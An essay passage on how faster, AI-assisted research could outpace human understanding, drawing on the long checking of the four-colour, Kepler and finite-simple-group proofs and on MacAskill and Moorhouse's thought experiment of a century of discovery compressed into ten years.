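If machines advance research faster, human students will have more to learn before they can follow it, and copying a machine doesn't shorten their education. People have coped so far partly by simplifying what they know, so that schoolchildren learn calculus that once occupied the best mathematicians in Europe. Jones's evidence suggests that simplification has not kept up even with the knowledge human researchers produce.

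### Three proofs that took decades

Mathematicians had to decide what to do about proofs that nobody could fully check long before AI wrote any:

| Result | Announced | Doubts settled | Simpler proof since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | Formal proof in 2005 | Fewer cases, but still needs a computer |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Early 1980s | Last known gap closed in 2004 | Shorter version, unfinished after ten volumes in 2023 |
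| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | Formal proof in 2014 | Better organised, but still needs a computer |

The four-colour theorem is that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. To prove this, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken supposed that some map needed five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it had to contain at least one of nearly 1,500 arrangements of regions. A computer then showed that it couldn't contain any of them, so no such map exists. Other mathematicians could follow this strategy without following the individual cases. In 1981, a student who checked part of the proof found a significant error, but it was in work that people had done by hand, and Appel and Haken repaired it.

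Twenty years later, another team reduced the number of arrangements to 633. Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner then produced a formal proof, which removed most of the remaining doubt. But after half a century of accepting the theorem, mathematicians still haven't found the short explanation that many of them hoped for. The answer to why four colours are enough is still that a computer has eliminated every possible exception.

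Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the greengrocer's pyramid, which fills about 74 percent of the space. Their proof relied heavily on computer calculations. A panel of twelve referees spent several years on it before reporting that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but couldn't check all of it. A journal published the proof in 2005. Hales wasn't satisfied with 99 percent, so he led a team of about twenty people who eventually completed a formal proof.

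The classification of finite simple groups is more worrying, even though people wrote almost all of it. These groups are the building blocks of symmetry, somewhat as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem sorts them into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred authors wrote the proof, in hundreds of papers totaling more than 10,000 pages. In the early 1980s, specialists announced that it was complete, and mathematicians began to rely on it. But one large case remained unfinished until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap with more than 1,000 pages of proof.

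Probably nobody has ever known every detail of that proof, and the number of people who know much of it has been shrinking. Once the theorem seemed proved, young mathematicians had little reason to enter the field. Some of the surviving experts began a new, shorter account partly because they feared the knowledge would disappear with them. Understanding of a result can therefore decline after people accept it, even without machines. This matches Thurston's experience with foliations, where students also left a subject that looked complete.

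The time needed to check such proofs has fallen sharply. The four-colour theorem was formally checked 29 years after its proof was announced, the Kepler conjecture after 16 years and the Riemann hypothesis after one day. There is no similar trend in how long it takes to find an explanation. Claude's much shorter version of the Riemann proof, finished within days, is a hopeful sign, because simplification used to take decades. But the mathematicians who produced the earlier proofs understood their strategy before they began the calculations, whereas Alpöge did not fully understand his. The three older examples are also famous because they caused trouble, so they may make difficult proofs look harder to absorb than they usually are.

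### A century in ten years

People outside science also have to keep up with new discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. People would have first walked on the Moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. If political events had sped up as well, the Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and about 30 former colonies would have become independent and written constitutions within a year.

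If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who helped negotiate, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course. The people involved already understood nuclear weapons, but they needed time to consider what the other side wanted and to talk one another out of bad ideas.

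MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that a uniform speed-up would only make the same history happen faster, so they add a version in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This is closer to what they expect from AI, which would speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug trials or particle physics, and would barely speed up human thought and conversation.

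Institutions follow their own timetables. American regulators must announce certain advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. Even in an emergency, the meeting on the first Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. If technology moved ten times as fast, those 15 days would bring as much change as five months do now. A four-year term of office would bring forty years' worth, so a government elected before the first working television might leave office after the arrival of nuclear missiles and communications satellites. The Clay Institute's two-year wait before awarding its prize would span twenty years' worth of change.

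The thought experiment isn't evidence that AI will compress a century into a decade. It also treats discovery as separate from the events around it, but the Second World War drove much of the work on radar, rockets and the atomic bomb. With less time to fight, build and argue, the world might not have produced the same inventions. That is a reason to expect slow institutions to hold technology back as well as fall behind it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers could help governments decide faster, but a legislature that wanted to see how one law worked before writing the next would still have to wait for people to live under it.
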